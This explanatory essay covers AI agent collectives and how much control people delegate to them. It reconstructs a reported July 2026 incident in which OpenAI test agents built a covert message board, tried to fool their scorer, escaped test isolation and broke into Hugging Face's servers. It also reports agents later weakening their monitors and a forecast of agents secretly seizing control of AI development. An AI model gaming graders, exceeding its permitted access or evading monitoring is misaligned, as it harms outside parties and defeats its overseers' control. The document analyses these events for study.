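# Collective AI with aims of its own: the dangers of giving it control

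## What is a collective AI, and what is it to give one control?

A collective AI is a group of AI agents that share information and divide work so that they act as one system. Some collectives have a controlling agent, while in others the members coordinate by agreement. Small collectives are already commercial products. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a research tool in which one agent plans a search and several others carry it out.

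The danger begins when people give such a system control over something they depend on, like a power grid, and it then works towards outcomes they did not set. A collective that runs the grid as its operators intended does not pose this danger. One with strange aims and no authority can still do harm, but people can shut it down without switching off anything they need.

### The basic terms

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A company can copy these weights like any other file, so it can run the same model thousands of times at once. Each running copy is called an instance.

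An agent is a model that is given tools and a task and chooses its own steps. The model reads the task and picks an action, such as searching the web or running a piece of code. Software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before picking its next action. Anthropic describes this as a model "autonomously using tools in a loop". Everything the agent has read and written during the job sits in its context window, which is the text the model can take in at one time.

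Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score covers only what the grader measures. If a coding agent's score depends on passing a set of tests, it can score as well by rewriting the tests as by repairing the program. Getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

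A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intended. The term usually refers to what a system tends to do across many tasks, whereas a single reward hack may only reflect a badly written task. The corresponding phrase for a collective is "aims of its own", meaning outcomes it steadily works towards that its host did not set. The host is the organisation, infrastructure or society in which the collective runs and which it ought to serve. The phrase describes behaviour and does not imply consciousness.

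### Two ways to build a collective

Anthropic's research tool has a controller, a lead agent that sets tasks for the others. It takes a user's question, makes a plan, saves the plan to memory and starts subagents, typically three to five at once. The lead agent gives each subagent an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Each subagent searches in its own context window and returns a condensed result. The lead agent reads the results and either starts more subagents or finishes. A final agent then matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

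The results depend heavily on how well the lead agent instructs its subagents. Early versions started fifty subagents for simple questions. When subagents were given only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Even so, on Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the use of more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so the figure does not separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of using more tokens.

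In that version, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish. It could not steer them while they worked, and they could not coordinate with one another, so everything passed through the lead agent. This makes the system easier to watch or stop, but it also lets the lead agent's mistakes spread to the subagents. Anthropic's engineers found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved.

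A group of AI agents can work together without a leader. In the CBS News article *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, says a swarm "divides the work, leaves notes for the next agent" and tries another approach when one fails. The notes can be as simple as a shared file. An agent opens the file, sees which parts of the job others have claimed, claims a free one, does it and records the result, including what did not work. The next agent starts from there. Nobody has to give orders, and no agent needs to know how many others there are.

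Members can coordinate faster through messages, since one can ask for help or propose a plan and the others can take it up or ignore it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used messages to divide up an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's remark a year earlier that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating" quickly became outdated.

Real systems can mix the two designs. A controller may direct other controllers, each with its own team. Subagents that share a folder may also start leaving each other notes, whether or not the designers planned for it, and the chart of who directs whom then no longer describes how the work gets done.

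### What the members share

Members that are instances of one model share its weights, and therefore its skills, its blind spots and the habits it learned in training. They will tend to respond alike to the same text. The members of a collective do not have to share weights, though. Anthropic's tool combined two models, and a collective could also combine models from rival companies.

Two instances with identical weights have separate context windows, so neither has any information about the other's work until text passes between them. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so what an agent finds out is lost with its context window unless something saves it. Anthropic's lead agent stores its plan outside the window because the system truncates the window beyond 200,000 tokens. A collective's memory therefore consists largely of files and messages, which people can read if they have access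 and enough time.

Goals are the hardest of the three to pin down, because a member's goals come from both its task instructions and its training. Under a controller, each member may receive only part of the overall task. A subagent that compiles a list of company directors, for example, does not need to know what the list is for. The group can therefore work towards a result that appears in no single member's instructions. In a headless group, members more often start from the same statement of the goal. Training gives every instance of a model the same tendencies before it receives a task, so members with different instructions may still tend towards the same behaviour.

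### Other things people call a hive mind

Newspapers and researchers use "swarm" and "hive mind" for several things that work quite differently.

Swarm robots are the oldest engineered example of collective AI. In the classic designs, each robot follows a few fixed rules, such as keeping a certain distance from its neighbours, and the group forms an orderly pattern that no robot represents internally. A language-model agent, by contrast, can read the group's plan, restate it, object to it or propose another. This makes a collective of such agents far more adaptable, and harder to predict from its designers' rules.

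Researchers also use the term "hive mind" to describe language models giving similar answers to open questions. If a thousand people each ask a different instance to come up with a name for a café, many of them may get the same name. Those instances have not communicated and do not share a task, so they are not a collective in the sense used here. The similarity could still matter inside a collective, because agents that reason alike can coordinate with very little communication.

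The idea began in fiction. H. G. Wells depicted an alien hive society in *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), Olaf Stapledon wrote of a "group mind" in *Last and First Men* (1930), and Edmond Hamilton used the term "hive mind" for bees in a 1942 novel. In the usual story, several minds merge into one consciousness and the individuals lose their will, as with the Borg of *Star Trek*. The members of an AI collective pass text to one another and don't need to merge in this way. Novelists did anticipate how engineers would structure collectives. Some fictional hives obey a queen, while others have no ruler, such as the packs of dog-like creatures in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), each of which forms a single person by exchanging thoughts as sound.

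The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more sober form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A collective superintelligence would reach that level by combining many separate reasoning systems that communicate and coordinate well enough to achieve far more together than any one of them could alone. Bostrom allows that a well-organised society of highly intelligent people might qualify. His concept covers what a group can do but leaves open what it would aim at. Even a collective of ordinary competence may be dangerous if it controls something important.

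David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose nonprofit Evitable advocates a moratorium on AI development, told CBS News that a swarm of agents resembles a bee colony, which divides up tasks without direction from the queen and might even be regarded as a single mind. The comparison describes coordination without a leader well. But a group can divide its labour efficiently without being a single agent, and philosophers have separate tests for whether a group is one.

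### Degrees of control

Delegation means giving a system authority to decide and act without someone approving each step. Four degrees of delegation are enough for most purposes: the system gives advice, acts after approval, acts unless someone vetoes the action, or acts without review.

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank designed for operating undersea equipment remotely and that Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. At level six of the refined scale, according to the online summary *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the computer begins to act but leaves the person a limited time to veto. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator,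 consultant, approver or observer. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise change what the agent does.

That scale goes straight from approver to observer, with no veto level in between. For a collective, the veto level is worth treating separately, because at that level silence counts as consent. The plan goes ahead whether the operator has studied it and agrees or is away from the desk.

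The labels also vary in meaning between scales. In the scale of Morris and colleagues (2023), which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets beside others, the "consultant" is the AI, and a human has to call on it. In the scale of Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the human, and the agent leads. *Defining AI Agents* also repeats a 2025 statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This may be true of systems that nobody can steer, but it is less reassuring about systems that people could steer but don't.

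Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be required to ask before every action, and a weak one can be allowed to run unsupervised for days. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator may work all day without supervision and still control nothing. Control in the full sense requires both permission to act unasked and tools that reach something important. On this view, a host that gives up control does so by choice, not because greater capability forced it to. That seems right about the design, though the agents of July 2026 acted well beyond anything their developers had authorised.

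Third, the "user" in their definitions is whoever issues the request, which inside a multi-agent system is often another agent. Every member of a collective might wait for approval and receive it from the controller, with no person involved at any stage. To find out how much a host has delegated, one has to look at the boundary between the collective and the people outside it.

### An invented example: the grid collective

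Suppose a company operates the electricity grid for a region of four million people and has put a collective of 500 agents under a controller in charge of the daily running. Three hundred of the agents watch lines and substations, 120 forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, 60 buy reserve power, and 20 check the work of the rest. The agents are all instances of one model, the controller runs on a larger one, and all of them write to a common log. The company has instructed the controller to match supply to demand, avoid outages and hold down costs. Each month it scores the collective on minutes of lost supply and money spent.

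On a hot afternoon, a transmission line approaches its safe limit. The collective's remedy is to reroute some power and cut off a steelworks for twenty minutes.

| Level of delegation | What happens on the grid |
|---|---|
| Advice | The collective recommends the cut. An operator in the control room decides, and works the switches. |
| Action after approval | The collective prepares the switching plan and waits. Nothing moves until the operator confirms. |
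| Action unless vetoed | The collective announces the plan and carries it out after sixty seconds unless the operator stops it. |
| Action without review | The collective cuts the supply at once. The operator can read about it in the log. |

A single collective can have different levels of control over different decisions. The company might only take the collective's advice on where to build new lines, require company approval before it cuts power to a hospital, and let it do routine switching without review.

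A collective can also move from one level to another while the rules stay the same. Suppose each of the 500 agents takes one action a minute, and a person needs ten seconds to judge one. Checking them all would take 83 people working without a break. With five people on shift, most actions would be approved without being checked, and most of those that deserved a veto would go through. The company's rulebook would still read "action after approval", but in practice the collective would be running the grid by itself. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver level, along with the risk that a misaligned agent might exploit an inattentive user to gain more autonomy.

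## What did the OpenAI agents do in July 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to write to one another, divided up work and set out to beat the test together. OpenAI had started each agent separately, with its own task, and meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorisation.

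In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used the collective's messages and transcripts to reconstruct how it worked internally. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI's report also covers the months before and the days after.

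### From stray notes to a message board

The messaging began by accident. On 8 May, during training, an agent without internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files. It looked for a workaround in one of its few tools, an internal store of software packages that many of OpenAI's agents shared, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a file it needed for its task. It reasoned that some other agent might have a copy, so it left a note in the store asking for it. By 13 May, more agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

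On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to agents that were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand at that point that there was a message board or why it mattered.

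The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to get a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them run for days. About 95 per cent of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent, and did so during the weeks when the earlier board was in use. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test.

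On 8 July, an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its exercise had no solution, because the flaw it had to use could never reveal the flag. It had noticed traces of other agents in the package store, so it created a folder there late that evening, using the folder's name to ask for ideas. Other agents found it and replied in the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents in the same tests had started another message board several hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it, and far fewer agents ever used it.

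Within an hour, one member had proposed a way to work out the flag for any exercise without doing it, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the members had read the published paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had reached its flag by the wrong route. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent that handed in its flag would have passed. Handing in an answer ended the run, so no member could learn this from another's experience. The collective therefore spent days trying to get past a check that apparently did not exist. In the process, agents broke out of the isolation that OpenAI had built around them and tried to deceive the scorer.

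### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were interested in Hugging Face as a source of information. On 9 July the founder found a restricted dataset on the site with records of another model's attempts at a related test, and asked on the board for help getting access to them. The next day agent 38148c gained a first level of access and shared it. Early on 11 July the same agent got considerably further. After a second agent repeated this and posted the result, hundreds of members dropped other work to join in. That afternoon an agent named JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's coordinators. By then about 60 per cent of the board's traffic concerned the attack.

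According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, later told an audience in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

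The agents found little there about the scorer. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all the central coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these runs but could not find out what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

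When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked anyone. The next day it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. An alarm about activity in OpenAI's own systems followed on 19 July. OpenAI connected the break-in with its tests on 20 July, and only then began the clean-up. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, counted this delay of about a week among the main findings.

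Wijk and colleagues found about 1,200 agents on the board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, although Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number on the board in the thousands. The 700 attackers were 58 per cent of the board's users, but some of the others had finished their runs before the attack began. A better measure of how readily members joined is the participation rate among the 533 agents that, according to Wijk and colleagues, had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. Over 90 per cent of them took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Around 50 stayed out, and the investigators describe hardly any agent that declined on principle.

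### How the members organised themselves

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same exercise as the founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so it could take over the research. The new agent wrote in its reasoning that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", then sent hundreds of assignments to specific agents.

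The agents seem to have been organised more loosely than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) implies when it calls the successor the new boss of a sprawling hierarchy. The successor sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July but had fallen to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack. Agents also split up their assignments and passed parts on, so the successor's influence extended beyond the agents it messaged directly. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that most agents ever worked for the successor, even indirectly.

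The members also sent far more messages to share what they had found than to give orders. Between 7 and 13 July, by the investigators' count, about 37,400 messages shared information or ideas, 19,300 asked questions or made requests, 6,700 reported results and 3,800 dealt with coordination. These messages, some 5,000 files and a few thousand automatic log entries make up the total of over 70,000. The collective had started as a leaderless group that coordinated through shared notes. It acquired several controllers as it grew, but none ran all of it.

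Members working on the same files got in one another's way, so they adopted a few terms as rules. An "owner" was in charge of a file or project. HOLD meant that others should leave something alone, STOP meant that they should stop what they were doing, and a VETO blocked a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another member had a copy, but the rule allowed only the owner to write to the file. That member looked for a precedent and found that an agent had once waited for a time before stepping in. It then announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. The owner thanked it after returning.

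The rules often worked less well than this. One agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about forty seconds to object. Nobody did, and since silence again counted as consent, it went ahead. Another agent found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

New conventions spread by imitation. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had trouble using the board because its top level was so crowded. It apparently came up with the same idea independently, and asked its correspondents to write to it in its own folder. Others began to copy this. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then started to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published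 keys, and together they signed 429 messages. At least one reader acted on a signature without checking it.

### Members that risked their own tasks

Agents could answer some questions about the scorer and the test machines only with an experiment that might crash their own run or make them fail their exercise. The agent that tried it would often not be there to see the result. The collective made such experiments possible because the other agents could read the result on the board.

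On 9 July, members noticed that a machine had restarted itself, and they wanted to know whether they could cause a restart on purpose. Agent 53927 had little budget left and agreed to try. It announced its experiment and then posted nothing more. Within ten minutes the others were warning one another not to repeat it, and its transcript ends at that point. Members were more careful after that. They collected reports of restarts, and when counterexamples came in, they dropped the theory that memory faults were the cause. Eventually they built an automatic log to time the restarts.

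The successor made the search for volunteers more systematic by appointing long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for members near the end of their budgets and talked them into risky experiments. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it appears to have run the experiment anyway.

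Axios described this as agents sacrificing their own, and the agents themselves used the word "sacrifice", but many of them thought they had little to lose. Agents that had already seen their flags by the wrong route believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did next. One agent in that position still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early, but then reasoned that its prospects were probably close to zero and that the sacrifice was therefore rational. Agent 49903, which had first suggested a way for finished agents to send back information about the scorer, called off its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its exercise too high for the likely benefit.

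The agents' cooperation went beyond small sacrifices. Some agents shared what they had found with no benefit to their own exercise, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of members relying on the others' work without contributing. They think the collective reached some results that even a very long-lived agent of the same ability could not have reached alone. In a footnote, they add that the agents had not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July, and that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

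### Why they did it

Most of the agents on the board had exercises they could not do. OpenAI reviewed its tests and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved exercises may be possible, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw.

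OpenAI also found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to take part. This makes sense, because an agent with days to spend on an exercise it can't solve will run out of legitimate approaches long before it uses up its allowance. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure, according to Wijk and colleagues. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt.

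The two investigations differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their exercises, and Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* repeated this in November. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the flags and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The researchers had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason for joining that appeared in the attackers' reasoning.

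| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target program restarted | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the collective | 21 |

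Both motives were evidently common. When the AI readers had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these tags closely. Still, their version better fits the fact that the board had held a recipe for the flags since its first night.

An agent trying to be sure of its grade is more worrying than one just looking for an answer. Even after it has an answer, it has a reason to keep gathering information about the people and programs that judge it, and to seek more access to do so.

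The table also shows that most of the agents had run into the same obstacle and hoped that someone would find a way past it. Many joined without a clear idea of how Hugging Face would help, hoping to find something useful to share. Only a quarter joined because of an assignment or a division of labour, and about a fifth expressed a wish to help the others. This is evidence against the popular views of the collective as an army under orders or as a brotherhood.

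None of the reasons in the table concerns an outcome that would last beyond the test. The closest is that some agents wanted to strengthen the collective in general, but the collective consisted of agents taking the same test. The investigation provides no positive evidence of long-term aims, but it was not designed to look for them, since its scope excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

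### How far the evidence can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

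They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to make this much public.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, along with the contents of the board. This was too much for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators warn that the anecdotes may therefore make the collective look better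 coordinated than it was. They did not catch the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) treated the investigation as a test of whether people will be able to counter rogue AI with AI of their own, and concluded that the idea had failed. That is too harsh, since the three investigators could not have covered the material in the time available without AI help. But relying on AI readers weakens some findings more than others. A simple text search could identify the agents that had used the board, while the findings on why agents acted as they did, and much of the story of recruiters and volunteers, depend far more heavily on the AI readers.

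### An outlier or a warning shot?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare and unexpected combination of events. The agents worked for a very long time on impossible exercises, and messages from other agents drew them away from their tasks. OpenAI also says the conditions were unlike those its customers encounter. In its own preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products reduced the tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

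Those experiments count in OpenAI's favour, but the word "rare" is hard to reconcile with its own timeline. Agents had built a message board in May, were using one again in late June, and started two within hours of each other on 8 July. Impossible tasks are not freak occurrences either. OpenAI concedes that it can hardly ensure that every task has a legitimate solution at the scale on which it trains models, and it trains them to be persistent. In October, OpenAI reported two more incidents, in which agents had tried to weaken the systems that monitor them, according to t3n's *Sicherheitsvorfall bei OpenAI* (2026). The July case may well be unusually large, but the kind of behaviour involved looks much less unusual.

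Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view that it was a major warning shot, and possibly the last. She argued that six months earlier, a typical publicly known reward hack involved a single agent editing its tests or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on research projects that outlasted individual members. Another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might motivate agents to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. The company would then hand more and more of its work to systems the operation had compromised, until the agents controlled the development of their successors.

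The comparison with earlier reward hacks is sound, but the forecast requires agents that not only keep getting more capable but also hide from people over a long period, which the July agents hardly tried to do. The deception investigators found was aimed almost entirely at automated checks. Cotra grants this, but replies that the agents could easily have focused on human investigators if those had been the obstacle. That is plausible, though one incident can't show it. The July events do establish the more modest claim that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, which is what Axios meant by "warning shot".

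Sceptics have mostly criticised how people told the story. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the successive message boards as three AI civilisations. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, objected to this humanising language, and the Cybernetic Forests essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* argues against the headlines about "rogue AI".

The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that an agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of plotting. Research has shown that models sometimes produce plausible reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer, and a model trained on a great deal of science fiction may reproduce its clichés when a prompt mentions AI. Newport had first explained the swarm as an ordinary controller with subagents, but corrected this on 1 September after reading the investigators' report more closely.

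Newport's objection is strong against any claim about what the agents felt, and it also weakens the table of motives, but it has less force against the account of what they did. The messages, the assignments and the break-in are actions, and they would need explaining even if every line of reasoning were invented. Text on a shared board also has effects whether or not it is sincere. Rao (2026), in an essay written with the help of AI, observes that when one agent posts a hypothesis and another changes its search because of it, the words have become part of how the collective works. For example, the false belief in a scorer that read transcripts directed the work of hundreds of agents.

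Rao also reports that the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf considers the case above all a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI ran persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a badly isolated environment and did not watch them closely enough. She argues that talk of rogue agents can distract from that. OpenAI's own timeline supports her account of the security failures. Better isolation might well have prevented the incident, but it would not have shown what such agents do once they can reach one another.

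The argument has since widened to whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In November, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the likelihood at close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). That is a personal estimate, and the July investigation measured nothing that could confirm or refute it.

Rao takes a position between the camps. He holds that the agents clearly made their own plans and partly built their own organisation, but that nobody has shown them inventing an independent final goal. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. But a collective can have aims of its own without having an independent final goal. OpenAI had not asked anyone to fool a scorer, yet hundreds of agents worked at it for days, so the collective had an aim of its own for that short time. Its host had given it no authority, and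 the agents had to take any access they gained beyond their own exercises, whereas a collective that runs a power grid would have such access from its first day.

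## Why would people give a collective control?

A company that puts a collective in charge of its grid or payments expects faster work or lower costs, but whether it gets them depends heavily on the job.

### What a group adds

A single agent takes one step at a time and has to fit the whole job into its context window. Members of a collective work in parallel, and each needs only its own part of the job in context. A hundred agents can read a hundred contracts in about the time one agent needs to read one. Members can also specialise. An agent that has spent hours on one type of fault has notes and tools that a newcomer lacks.

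Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of these advantages in which 45 agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had the same prompt, its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each was real and new. The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 vulnerabilities. Independent agents running on the same model, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21.

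Those two totals exaggerate the benefit of teamwork. The group used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents used 6.5 million, and about half of the group's finds lay outside the core directories to which the researchers had confined the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods found roughly as many flaws per token. But the group had chosen where to look, and only 12 flaws turned up in both sets. Some of the gain therefore came from giving the agents more discretion, which is itself a small transfer of authority. The choice of model also mattered, since the same kind of group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

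OpenAI now trains its models for this kind of cooperation. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews after the July attack that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents. It gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train" and credited the eventual success mainly to more general and powerful models. The July agents built their message board without permission, but OpenAI had been training its models to cooperate.

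### Ten thousand agents and a famous problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a collective had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen.

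People steered the work throughout. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can fail to. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other problems, showed them this solution, and used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step.

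Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported on the day that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. It also stressed how much the proof owes to a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. A month later, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean code with OpenAI's written proof and found that the two do not match. At one point the written proof claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of the input, while the bound proved in the code needs five and is therefore weaker. In their view, the code shows that the theorem is true but leaves open whether the written argument is correct.

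The mismatch is "unlikely to be fatal", according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is probably sound, but reviewers still need to check the written explanation as usual.

It is much less clear that the problem needed 10,000 agents. Brown said he had no evidence that it did, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because of the expense. Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, said the computing for the actual run cost several million dollars. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," Brown said, giving most of it to the model. The company's next release supports his view. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts, nearly every one produced by a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express'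 *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The manuscripts dealt with other problems, so this is not a controlled comparison either.

Even if the group could do nothing that the model couldn't do alone, it saved time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how much faster groups work, using a formula from economics in which *n* workers finish a job *n*^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, the workers don't slow each other down. Ord puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups running GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. If that range also held for the Navier–Stokes agents, 10,000 of them would have worked 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed between one year and a little over six to do what the group did in 88 hours.

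Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 point the same way. Understanding AI reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 or 30 caught up when given more time. However, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found in September that groups beat single agents on some tests even when the single agent had plenty of time, and that only a group could finish one of the tasks. It's unclear whether collectives make new things possible or mostly do the same things faster, but the difference may not matter much to a company with a deadline.

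### When one agent does better

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most careful comparison of single agents with small teams. They tested nine models in five arrangements: one agent alone, a team whose members never communicate, a team under a controller, a team of equals that debate, and a team with both a controller and direct contact between members. All five had the same tools and total computing budget. Across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task, the teams scored on average 0.3 per cent worse than the single agent, but the gap varied hugely between combinations.

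| Type of task | Score of teams compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57 to 81 per cent higher |
| Web research | From 35 per cent lower to 9 per cent higher |
| Office tasks | From 11 per cent lower to 6 per cent higher |
| Repairing software | 2 to 15 per cent lower |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 39 to 70 per cent lower |

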